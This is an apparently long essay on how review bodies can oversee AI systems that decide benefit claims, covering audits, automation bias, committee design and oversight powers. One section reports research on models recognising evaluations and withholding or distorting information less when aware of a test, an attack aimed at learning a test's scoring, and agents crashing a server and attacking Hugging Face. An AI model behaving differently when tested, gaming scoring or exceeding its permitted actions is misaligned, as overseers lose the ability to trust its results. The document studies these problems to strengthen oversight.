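Suppose a system refuses 100,000 claims in a year, 10,000 of them wrongly. If claimants appeal 3% of the wrong refusals and win every time, the authority overturns 300 decisions and can truthfully report that it had to correct only 0.3% of its refusals, even though 10% were wrong. The share of appeals that succeed is no better a measure of error, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. And if the authority makes the appeal form longer, fewer people will finish it and the figures will improve.

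The Algemene Rekenkamer found that Dutch organisations often relied on error messages when they processed cases in bulk, and took the absence of messages as proof that the algorithm worked. They did not always compare the inputs with the outputs, so they could miss people who had dropped out of the process.

Complaints are still worth reading closely. Twenty appeals about back pay are weak evidence of the overall error rate, but they give the review body a good reason to inspect back-pay decisions next.

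### Random audits and the limits of 300 cases

The basic form of routine oversight is a case audit. The review body picks cases at random from all those the system has closed, including approvals and abandoned claims, and checks each against the file and the law.

Suppose the review body randomly samples 300 of two million decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and the bound is about 3/*n*, or 1% for a sample of 300.

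If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen cases and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the system's error rate is below about 1%. A system with a 1% error rate, which would make 20,000 wrong decisions in two million, would still pass such an audit without a single error about one time in twenty. If the reviewers found one error, the upper bound would rise to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require 3,000 cases without an error, which would take 1,000 hours to review at 20 minutes each.

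The audit reveals much less about small groups. A group that forms 2% of the caseload has 40,000 of the two million decisions but only about six of the 300 in the sample. The shortcut is too rough for a sample that small, but the full formula gives an upper bound of 39% on the group's error rate. The system could get more than 15,000 of that group's cases wrong, and the audit might still find no errors.

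To fix this, the review body can draw a separate sample of 300 from the group, but it then needs to know who belongs to the group. The Algemene Rekenkamer noted that the Dutch police had collected nationality data they did not need, because their crime-forecasting algorithm did not use it. A reviewer looking for bias might have wanted that data. The review body could collect such details itself, for the sampled cases only, and withhold them from the authority.

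These figures assume that the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 70%, the bound for 300 clean cases rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

### Checking the answers another way

Automation bias will probably make reviewers miss more errors if they see the system's answer first. In a blind re-decision, officials receive the original file without the output and decide the case afresh. Two officials should decide each case separately, to show how often people disagree. If they differ from each other in 8% of cases, a system that differs from each of them in 8% isn't obviously worse. The method costs at least twice as much per case, and it can't correct a bad file, because officials won't have the cleaner's payslips if the system never asked for them.

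Test cases with known answers are better than random samples for checking rare situations. A random sample of 300 claims may include none with back pay, but one invented claim with ten months of back pay would expose the error. Reviewers can also submit pairs of claims that differ only in one fact that should not affect the result, such as the applicant's nationality. A system built on a language model may give different answers to the same claim on different days, so reviewers need to run each test several times.

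The review body should take the correct answers to its test cases from the law rather than the system's specification, which may itself contain an unlawful rule. It should keep the cases secret and replace them regularly, since a designer who knows them can fix how the system handles those cases and nothing else. Even then, the cases only reveal errors that somebody thought to test for.

None of this shows whether people are better off than before. To find out, the review body should use the same blind method to measure how often the old caseworkers were wrong. It has to start early, because the authority may reassign the caseworkers within months of the launch. If the system makes mistakes in 2% of cases and the caseworkers did in 3%, the system has the better rate, but it may refuse everyone with back pay month after month, whereas caseworkers' mistakes tend to be scattered. One correction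 could help all of those people at once, though. A fair comparison also counts the claims that people started and abandoned.

Live monitoring covers the time between audits. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which people stop single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which they examine totals over days or weeks. Unfairness to a group usually shows up only in the totals. Useful figures include the shares of refusals and abandoned claims, and the number of cases that enter the system but never leave it. A body that checks these figures every week will sooner or later see an alarming one by chance, so it needs stricter thresholds than a single audit would.

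Monitoring is good at catching change. An agent's behaviour can drift as it takes in new information, even without a new release, and last year's audit will not reveal that. Reed and colleagues conclude that reviewing past decisions becomes ineffective for managing risk. That seems right for preventing harm, but only a review of past decisions can identify the people whom the authority has to repay. Monitoring can also miss an error that has been there from the start. If the system has miscalculated back pay since its first day, a graph of its results will show no change.

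### Models that recognise a test

Test results are useful only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave AI models a thousand prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

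Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that OpenAI models were less likely to withhold or distort relevant information when their written reasoning showed awareness of a test, and its experiments suggested that the awareness was a cause. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack describes a related problem, since it concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring worked.

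These experiments tested whether models would deceive or break rules, not whether they could do routine calculations such as adding up bank deposits. A system that miscounts back pay will probably make the same mistake in a test. The concern that a system will behave differently when tested is greater for agents that have wide discretion and whose designers trained them to score well. Ordinary software can also cheat, as when Volkswagen's engineers wrote code that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions while the tests lasted.

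The best defence against a system that behaves differently when tested is to make tests look like its ordinary work. Reviewers can take a real closed case, change the names and one relevant fact, and put it in the live queue. A later block, hidden from the system, stops any payment or letter from going out. Reviewers can then compare the results with those of the random audit. If the system makes far fewer errors in announced tests than in sampled real cases, reviewers should judge it by the real cases.

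### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit has probably done more than any other national auditor to put such checks into practice. It set out a framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) because the government had none, and applied it to nine algorithms in 2022. The framework covers four areas, which are management and accountability, model and data, privacy, and IT controls, and includes ethical questions in each. The court scored the risk that remained on each important point, and an algorithm failed if any of its scores was high.

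Three algorithms passed. One helps assess whether people are medically fit to drive, another matches traffic fines to vehicle owners, and the third alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may need checking.

Six systems failed. The main problem with those for housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic support for businesses was IT controls, because the organisations could not tell whether only the right staff could access the data or change the algorithm. The crime-forecasting system, a search tool for migrants' records and the passport photo checker failed on several counts, including a lack of checks for bias. In the business support scheme, nobody had analysed the differences between what firms claimed and what they received, so the court could not determine whether the agency was right to grant or refuse those claims.

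The court chose systems that it thought likely to have problems, and it warns against generalising from them to the whole government. A pass means that the organisation had taken measures against the main risks, but it doesn't give an error rate. In the police case, a minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the court could not conclude whether the selection criteria had been discriminatory without looking deeper into the algorithm.

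The results only partly apply to AI administrators. Four of the nine algorithms made some decisions automatically, but all four were technically simple, and claims that did not meet the conditions for automatic approval went to an official. The two complex systems only supported staff. The framework has therefore not yet been tested on a system that reads documents, chooses its own steps and refuses people by itself. Still, organisations that lose track of who can change a decision tree are unlikely to keep better track of who can change an agent.

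The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that the state secretary for digitisation promised to tackle the shortcomings. But the court found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed at odds with her intentions.

Later checks suggest it was right to worry. In September 2024 the Algemene Rekenkamer (2024) rated the remaining risk of the migration search tool as high and was auditing it again. It had also found weak IT controls in an algorithm that border guards use on passenger data. That summer the Dutch data protection authority complained that "very little has changed" since a parliamentary inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal, in which algorithms had played a key part (DutchNews, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*,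 2024). In May 2026 the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) called for improvements to an algorithm that Customs uses for export controls.

In 2022, the police had not carried out a data protection assessment for their crime-forecasting system. Four years later, the court found the same gap in iTrechter, another police system, which applies profiles to personal data. Its answers to parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), add that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. For about half of the profiles examined, the police had not explicitly justified the need for the personal data. They also could not always show that the system was secure, because parts of the software are outdated. According to the answers, officers do support their choice of characteristics with objective information, and a public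 prosecutor reviews the reasons for each profile.

The Netherlands Court of Audit now examines three algorithms a year as part of its annual audit, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). Its October 2024 survey counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, 120 of them in regular use. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the government had not properly assessed the dangers of about half the systems and that only 5% appeared in the official register. At three a year, the court would need 40 years to examine the 120 systems in regular use. An audit office can set the standard and publicize the failings of a few systems, but routine inspection needs a body with more staff and fewer other duties.

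## How well groups of people judge a machine's decisions

A reviewer can have all the right files and still miss the error. The cleaner's bank statement identifies her back pay, but the reviewer also sees a finished refusal with an income figure filled in, and may check only whether that figure is over the limit.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research on aviation and monitoring jobs has found two forms of automation bias. People overlook problems that a machine fails to flag, and they act on its advice when it is wrong. The back-pay error makes both mistakes more likely, since the system flags nothing unusual and has already refused the claim.

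### Experiments with volunteers and professionals

The strength of the bias depends on the task and on the person doing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. People were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra effort or if they thought well of AI. An authority could easily create the same problem by letting officers issue a refusal with one click but requiring them to fill in a form to change it.

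Expertise helps, though not always by much. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with volunteers from the online panel Prolific on decisions about tutoring. When the AI showed a wrong label, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the volunteers 75.5%. Some of them would have been wrong without the AI, but people who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions.

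In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public did an identification task with AI advice. On easy items where the advice was wrong, a cadet had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for a member of the public. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Studies may also overstate automation bias because of whom they recruit. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about. The four studies that found no bias all tested experts on tasks suited to their work. The survey's breakdown of the nine adds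 up to ten, so its counts are approximate. Benefits officers are experts too, but one who has to clear 400 cases a day has a similar incentive to hurry.

Professionals can also ignore good advice and still pick up a system's biases. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. Some decided alone, while others saw recommendations from either a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned those who saw the generic system's recommendations that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

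Professionals given the generic system followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, but those with the generic system favoured men. Participants did not follow either system very closely, however. Even when a system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this tendency to discount a machine's advice algorithm aversion. An authority may therefore be wrong to cite frequent overrides as proof of good oversight, because officers can override the system in the wrong cases.

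Better systems can also make the reviewer's job harder. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (2026) tested whether people notice when software wrongly matches two faces. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but the remaining ones were harder for reviewers to spot. At the strictest setting, untrained reviewers still caught about 80% of the false matches.

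The reviewers scored only about 1 on d′, a measure of how well they could tell false matches from true ones, where 0 is guesswork. Under the standard model for d′, reviewers with that score who catch 80% of false matches also reject about 44% of true ones. A benefits reviewer with the same record would reopen many correct decisions.

### Child protection teams that improved on the score

The best evidence that oversight can work comes from a US county's child protection service. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial there covering 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. They could ignore the score, but consulted it in at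 least 73% of those decisions.

Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams could see the score, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. They also investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before, so they were not simply following the score. They seem to have chosen better which of those children to investigate. The score summarised the family's history, and the team also knew what the caller had just reported, which was information the algorithm didn't have. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases.

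The researchers could not legally let the algorithm decide alone, so they used favourable assumptions to estimate how well it would have done. The teams with the score did better than that estimate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The algorithm alone would also have investigated Hispanic and low-income families more often.

This applies only partly to a review body. The social workers made the decision themselves, whereas reviewers of an AI administrator usually see a decision after it has been acted on. The trial also compared teams with and without a score, rather than teams with individuals. Grimon and Mills could not establish statistically whether the score helped larger teams more than smaller ones, and they had not randomised team size. An AI agent that takes 40 steps also gives a reviewer far more to check than a single score does. *Human oversight of agentic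 systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, which leaves a gap in the evidence on agents.

### Ben Green's case against relying on an overseer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argues that evidence suggests most people can't reliably do what these policies ask of overseers. The policies may then do harm by reassuring the public about faulty systems and by letting vendors and agencies shift blame to the person who was supposed to catch the mistakes. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn of an illusion of control when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to prevent it.

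Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

The child protection trial weakens Green's premise, since the social workers made good use of an algorithm, but it supports his remedy. The social workers had information that the algorithm lacked, and about a quarter of their discussions lasted 15 minutes or more. A rule that "a human must approve each decision" guarantees neither extra information nor time for discussion. An agency that had run this trial could give Green the evidence he wants, but a benefits office that allows a minute per case would need its own trial.

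But institutions are also made up of people, so a committee that reviews an agency's evidence can defer to the designer's presentation just as an officer defers to what her screen shows. Whether the committee does better than the officer depends partly on whether its members tend to make the same mistakes.

### The jury theorem and its conditions

The usual argument for committees goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each committee member has the same chance of being right, above 50%. It also assumes that members make their mistakes independently and vote for the answer they believe. Under these conditions, the majority vote of a committee with an odd number of members, at least three, is more likely to be right than any one member, and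 its chance of being right approaches 100% as the committee grows.

If five members each independently have a 70% chance of being right, the majority has about an 84% chance of being right. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three members are right (30.9%), exactly four are right (36.0%), and all five are right (16.8%).

People's judgements contain a good deal of random error, which a vote can cancel out. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a model trained only to predict judges' decisions about releasing defendants. The model did better at reducing crime than the judges it imitated, probably in part because it applied their habits more consistently.

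Now suppose the designer briefs all five members together. With probability 0.6, they all adopt the same judgement from that briefing, which is right 70% of the time. Otherwise they judge independently. The majority's accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.84, or about 75%, so most of the benefit of having five members is lost.

Adding members barely improves accuracy. A committee of nine would be right about 78% of the time, and a committee of any size at most 82%, because in 60% of cases its members would still share a single judgement. Five independent members would be right more often than a thousand who attended the same briefing.

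The example also makes the favourable assumption that the shared judgement is as accurate as a member's own. If the briefing never mentions back pay, the shared judgement may be right in only 40% of the disputed cases. The committee's accuracy would then fall to about 57%, lower than that of one person who had missed the meeting.

Independent voting does not help when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. The tutors in *AI Knows Best?* gave the right answer only 34% of the time when the AI label was wrong. If five such people voted independently between two answers, the majority would be right about 22% of the time. A vote would therefore be less accurate than one person's judgment in the cases where the authority most needs a reviewer. Members should judge the file before they see the system's answer, as in the blind re-decisions that an audit can use.

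Groups may rely on an AI model more than individuals do, whether it is right or wrong. Chiang, Lu and colleagues found this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), where people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The groups' decisions were, however, fairer by one measure. A committee therefore needs some way to keep its members' judgements independent.

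### Separate briefings, written judgements and a critic

The simplest change is to stop the designer from briefing the whole committee at once. Two members might hear from the designer first, while the others start by reading closed cases or talking to appeals officers or advisers who help claimants. If this halves the chance of a shared judgement, from 0.6 to 0.3, the committee's accuracy rises from 75% to about 80%.

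But members who miss the designer's explanation may understand the system less well. If each is right only 65% of the time, the committee's accuracy drops to 73%, and the separate briefings do more harm than good. A review body should therefore give every member the same documents and vary only who explains them.

Members also need to share in the meeting what they learned separately, and often they don't. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave the members of each group different facts about candidates for a post. The groups often missed the best candidate because they mostly discussed what everyone already knew. A chair can counter this by asking each member what they found that the others may not have seen.

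Members should write down their judgements before the discussion, so that a confident speaker can't sway them before they have made up their minds. But they shouldn't read one another's judgements straight away. *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) reported that people who first learned what the others preferred paid less attention to the evidence that followed. The chair could collect the judgements, keep them sealed while the members go through the evidence, and open them just before the final vote.

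A review body can also use the sealed judgements to estimate how independent its members are, by giving them test cases with known answers. Five independent members who are each right 70% of the time will all be wrong in about 0.2% of cases. If they share one judgement 60% of the time, that rises to 18%. If all five keep making the same mistake, the chair should find out where they got it. The cases have to be about equally difficult, because even independent members can all get a few very hard ones wrong.

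An assigned critic, often called a devil's advocate, is easy to appoint but may not achieve much. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one who played the part. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) found that groups made better decisions when members disagreed at the start, even if nobody began with the right answer. So the chair should look through the written judgements for someone with real doubts and give that person time to investigate them. If nobody has any, an assigned critic who can request extra files is better than one who only raises objections in the meeting.

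Most of this research used short laboratory problems, while review bodies spend months on a system and get to know its designer. The measures are easy enough to try anyway, but a review body should run them on test cases and keep only those that reduce its errors.

### AI tools for reviewers

AI can reduce the burden on reviewers, especially if it helps them find the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gave reviewers citations to help them judge whether uncontested debt claims met each requirement. Average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points from about 88%, which cut mistakes by almost half. Reviewers also spent over 25% less time on each requirement, and made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance of a written-off debt.

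These reviewers were checking facts they could look up in the documents, much as a benefits reviewer does with a bank statement. An assistant that highlighted the words "back pay" would probably help her a good deal, but one that only labelled the refusal "correct" would give her another answer to defer to.

Reviewers can also use AI to choose which cases to examine, but this is riskier because they never see the errors the AI misses. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence. Its experiment covered one task and one model and did not observe any reviewers.

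A simulation of SNAP, the US food assistance programme, suggests how much a second way of finding errors helps. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) estimated how many jurisdictions could reach a target for payment errors if reviewers examined only the cases that AI flagged, and how many could if they also carried out ordinary reviews. The simulation assumed that reviewers corrected 80% of the real errors among the flagged cases.

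| Share of detectable errors that AI flags | Jurisdictions reaching the target with AI-only review | With AI and ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 25 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

In simulations, ordinary review combined with a mediocre tool reached the target in more places than a perfect tool did alone. These results depend on the reviewers' assumed success rate. When that rate fell from 80% to 60%, AI-only review reached the target in 17 places and the combination reached it in 24.

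The simulation doesn't cover a tool that makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. If an AI administrator makes 1,000 errors and the tool catches 80% of them, 200 remain. But if both run on the same language model, the tool may also read the cleaner's 3,000 euros as one month's salary. If it makes the same mistake as the system in half of the 1,000 cases and catches 80% of the other 500, 600 errors remain. Testing the tool on another system's errors would not reveal this.

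Buying the tool from a different company may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

Consulting more AI tools may improve decisions only up to a point. In two of the three tasks in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who received advice from three AI systems made more accurate decisions than people who received it from one, but five systems brought no further benefit.

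A review body can get a more independent check by changing the method or the data. For example, a short conventional program can recalculate income from payslips and the tax register without interpreting the bank statement. It will have its own faults, but it is unlikely to mistake arrears for salary for the same reason a language model would. The reviewers should also open some randomly chosen cases that no tool has flagged, and write down their own judgement before seeing anyone else's, including the tool's.

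## What powers the review body should have over the system

If the reviewers conclude that the system wrongly refuses everyone with back pay, what happens to the cleaner's claim depends on the review body's powers. The body may only be able to write to the authority, or it may be able to stop every such refusal the same afternoon.

The table lists eight powers from weakest to strongest. The middle column assumes a body that answers to parliament.

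| Power | Who can overrule the body | What abuse it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The authority, by doing nothing | The authority presents the review as an endorsement |
| Demand reasons | The authority, once it has replied | Stock replies, or so many demands that staff do little else |
| Publish | A court, on grounds of secrecy or privacy | Reports timed to hurt a minister |
| Approve in advance | A court, or the minister with public reasons | Endless requests for one more test |
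| Set limits | A court, or the minister with public reasons | Limits that quietly block a lawful policy |
| Suspend | A court, or the minister with public reasons | Stopping a policy the members dislike |
| Order changes | A court | Members redesign the system and then review their own work |
| Retire the system | Parliament or a court | Closing a system that nothing can replace |

A review body with a strong power usually needs the weaker ones too. If it could suspend the system but not demand reasons for a decision, it might have to stop a million payments to get an answer.

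### Advice, reasons and publication

Many committees can only advise. Agencies in New South Wales must refer an AI system to the state's AI Review Committee if the official assessment framework rates its risk as high or critical. According to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*, the agencies keep "full decision-making authority and accountability". An agency that disagrees with the committee can go ahead with the system. If the committee advised it to wait, the agency could also announce that the system has been reviewed without mentioning that advice.

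The committee's members include outside experts, an assistant police commissioner and the state's chief information and digital officer, who leads delivery of government technology platforms. Serving officials know how agencies work, but they may have to assess their colleagues' projects. Publishing the committee's advice next to the agency's reply would make such conflicts of interest easier to spot.

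The ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police in England cannot order the force to abandon a system, because the chief constable makes the decisions. But it publishes its papers, and in 2020 WIRED used them to report that a system for predicting serious violence had a coding error that had made it look much more accurate than it was.

A review body with the power to demand reasons can require the authority to answer in writing by a deadline. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has a version of this power. Meta must respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations within 60 days, though it may reject them. In the cleaner's case, a named official would have to explain why the authority counts ten months of arrears as one month's income. The official might find the legal error while drafting the answer. If the authority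 sends a stock reply, the review body should be able to return it once, and publish it if the next reply is no better.

AI companies have recently given some outside evaluators the power to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place evaluators inside the company and give them the same access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. By mid-October, six METR employees had offices, hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need the company's approval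 to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

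Even limited publication rights can produce real criticism. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and wording of a survey that Anthropic had cited as evidence of low risk. But the arrangement is voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies have considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish. Anthropic also pays one evaluator, Accenture, directly and runs a joint business group with it.

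The law should give a public review body the right to publish its reports, and a court should rule on disputed redactions. The law could also fix publication dates in advance so that no one can time a report for an election.

### Approval in advance and limits

If the review body has a power of approval, the authority can't launch the system or make major changes to it until the body agrees. Reed and colleagues note that regulators of physical autonomous systems, such as self-driving vehicles, tend to rely on testing and certification before use. Agents are harder to certify because the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means. If the designer replaces the underlying language model in June, an approval given in March is weak evidence about the system now running. Approval should therefore lapse after a fixed period, and also whenever there is a change to the model, the agent's tools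 or the types of case the agent handles.

The Decoder reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for a government agency that could block or withdraw AI models with unacceptable risks, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft.

OpenAI already has an internal body with a power of approval, the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company. The committee can require safety measures and halt a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had delayed models on other occasions. He said it had met no resistance.

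The committee has used its power, but OpenAI has not published which decisions count as safety and security, so outsiders don't know what needs the committee's approval. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI resumed hacking tests three days after its agents had crashed an internal server, and agents in those tests went on to attack Hugging Face. It is not publicly known whether anyone consulted the committee before the tests resumed.

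Other developers are often no clearer about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published safety policies and found it unclear who held the final decision or a veto. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still found that leading companies' policies sometimes lacked clear decision authority and independent audits. A public authority can avoid this uncertainty about who decides by listing the decisions that need approval. For a benefits system, the list might include the launch, a new model, a new type of claim and any new power to act without an officer.

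Delay is the easiest way to abuse a power of approval. Members who fear blame can always ask for another test, and the people who would have received their money sooner never find out about the delay. The law could give the body 60 days to decide, with one extension if it publishes its reasons.

Limits let the system run only within a boundary. For example, the body might let it grant claims by itself but require an officer to decide every refusal. If the system proposes 100,000 refusals a year, officers would have about 400 to decide each working day. At 20 minutes each, these would take about 133 hours a day, or the work of about 19 officers. The system could still grant the other 1.9 million claims automatically. This limit would have protected the cleaner if the officers had time to open her bank statement, but it would do nothing about overpayments.

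A limit works best when the agent has no means of crossing it. An agent told not to send refusal letters may misread the instruction and send one anyway, but it can't do so without access to the letter system. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents built this way. The software blocks agents from voting anywhere but the town hall, whatever they write.

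Members of the review body could misuse limits on the system to make policy. For example, members who disapprove of recovering overpayments could cap recoveries at ten a month and justify the cap as a precaution. The body should therefore state the risk each limit addresses, and each limit should expire unless the body renews it.

### Suspension, ordered changes and retirement

Suspension temporarily stops some or all decisions. Whether to use it depends on the harm from continuing, the harm from stopping and the quality of the fallback. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose rules for emergency stops at an AI laboratory that would also suit a public body. A stop would be short, and only an independent body could extend it. The laboratory could appeal quickly. The supervisor would have to publish every override with a name and a reason, and record its decisions not to act.

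European law places the duty to stop a system mainly on the organisation that uses it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the designer of a high-risk system to build it so that people can disregard or reverse an output and interrupt the system, for example with a stop button. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. If the organisation has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the designer and the national regulator. The regulator can demand corrections and, if nobody makes them, restrict or withdraw the system. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits, but it doesn't mention systems that score public tenders.

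These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

Even when the duties apply, they won't require an independent review body. The person with the stop button may work for the deploying authority and have 400 cases to clear that day. A country that wants an outside body to be able to stop the system has to grant that power itself.

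In the United States, Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) requires federal agencies to discontinue a high-impact use of AI if they can't bring its risks under control. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for these uses, including testing before launch, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. However, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, on the grounds that following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The same agency therefore decides whether to stop a use and whether to exempt it from a required practice. The memorandum doesn't bind the states, which run many benefit programmes.

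A review body's orders can apply to one case or to the whole system. A decision by Meta's Oversight Board on a single post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law, but the Board's policy recommendations are advisory. A benefits review body with the same powers could order the authority to pay the cleaner, but it could only recommend correcting the income rule. If the system had wrongly refused 10,000 people, the review body would have to issue 10,000 orders or rely on the authority to apply one ruling to everyone. A public review body should at least be able to order the same remedy for everyone affected by the same error.

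Retiring a system is hard to undo because the staff who know it leave and the contract ends. A review body can often get the same result by refusing to renew its approval. The authority then has to make a new case for the system, and parliament can still decide to pay for a better one.

### The definition of control in "Who Can Say No?"

The October 2026 paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues provides a definition of control that can be used to judge these arrangements. Under this definition, a person has control if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse the result. They must also be able to intervene while it can still change the outcome, and stand to lose something if they fail to act.

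In the benefits case, detecting the problem means finding the back-pay error, and challenging the decision means making the authority defend its income rule. Stopping the system prevents the next refusal. Reversing the decision means paying the arrears, but if the cleaner has lost her flat by then, the money may not get it back. The paper counts only prevention as control when harm can't be reversed. A review body should therefore insist on advance approval for decisions that could lead to eviction, even if it is willing to suspend other decisions later.

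By this definition, the New South Wales committee and the embedded evaluators have no control, because they cannot stop anything. The definition may be too strict, since a published report can embarrass an authority into stopping the system. According to the paper, bank supervisors use their milder powers a thousand times for each use of the strongest, but a warning works because an order may follow.

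Holding a strong power isn't enough either, because a review body may never use it. The Swiss financial regulator FINMA worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the power to stop a system to have been used or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that it hasn't been. They warn against counting stops as a score, because frequent stops could mean either careful supervision or a badly run system. Outsiders can learn more from the number of decisions that changed after a challenge.

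The paper supports its case with fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee to quarantine, but concedes that neither these nor the theories it draws on prove that its proposals would work. One of its examples, the rule that a "no-go" from any station stops a rocket launch, fits public administration poorly. Postponing a launch usually harms few people, but a benefits office that stops paying can leave thousands of families without rent money, so the power to halt its work needs more safeguards.

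### The power to stop and the power to steer

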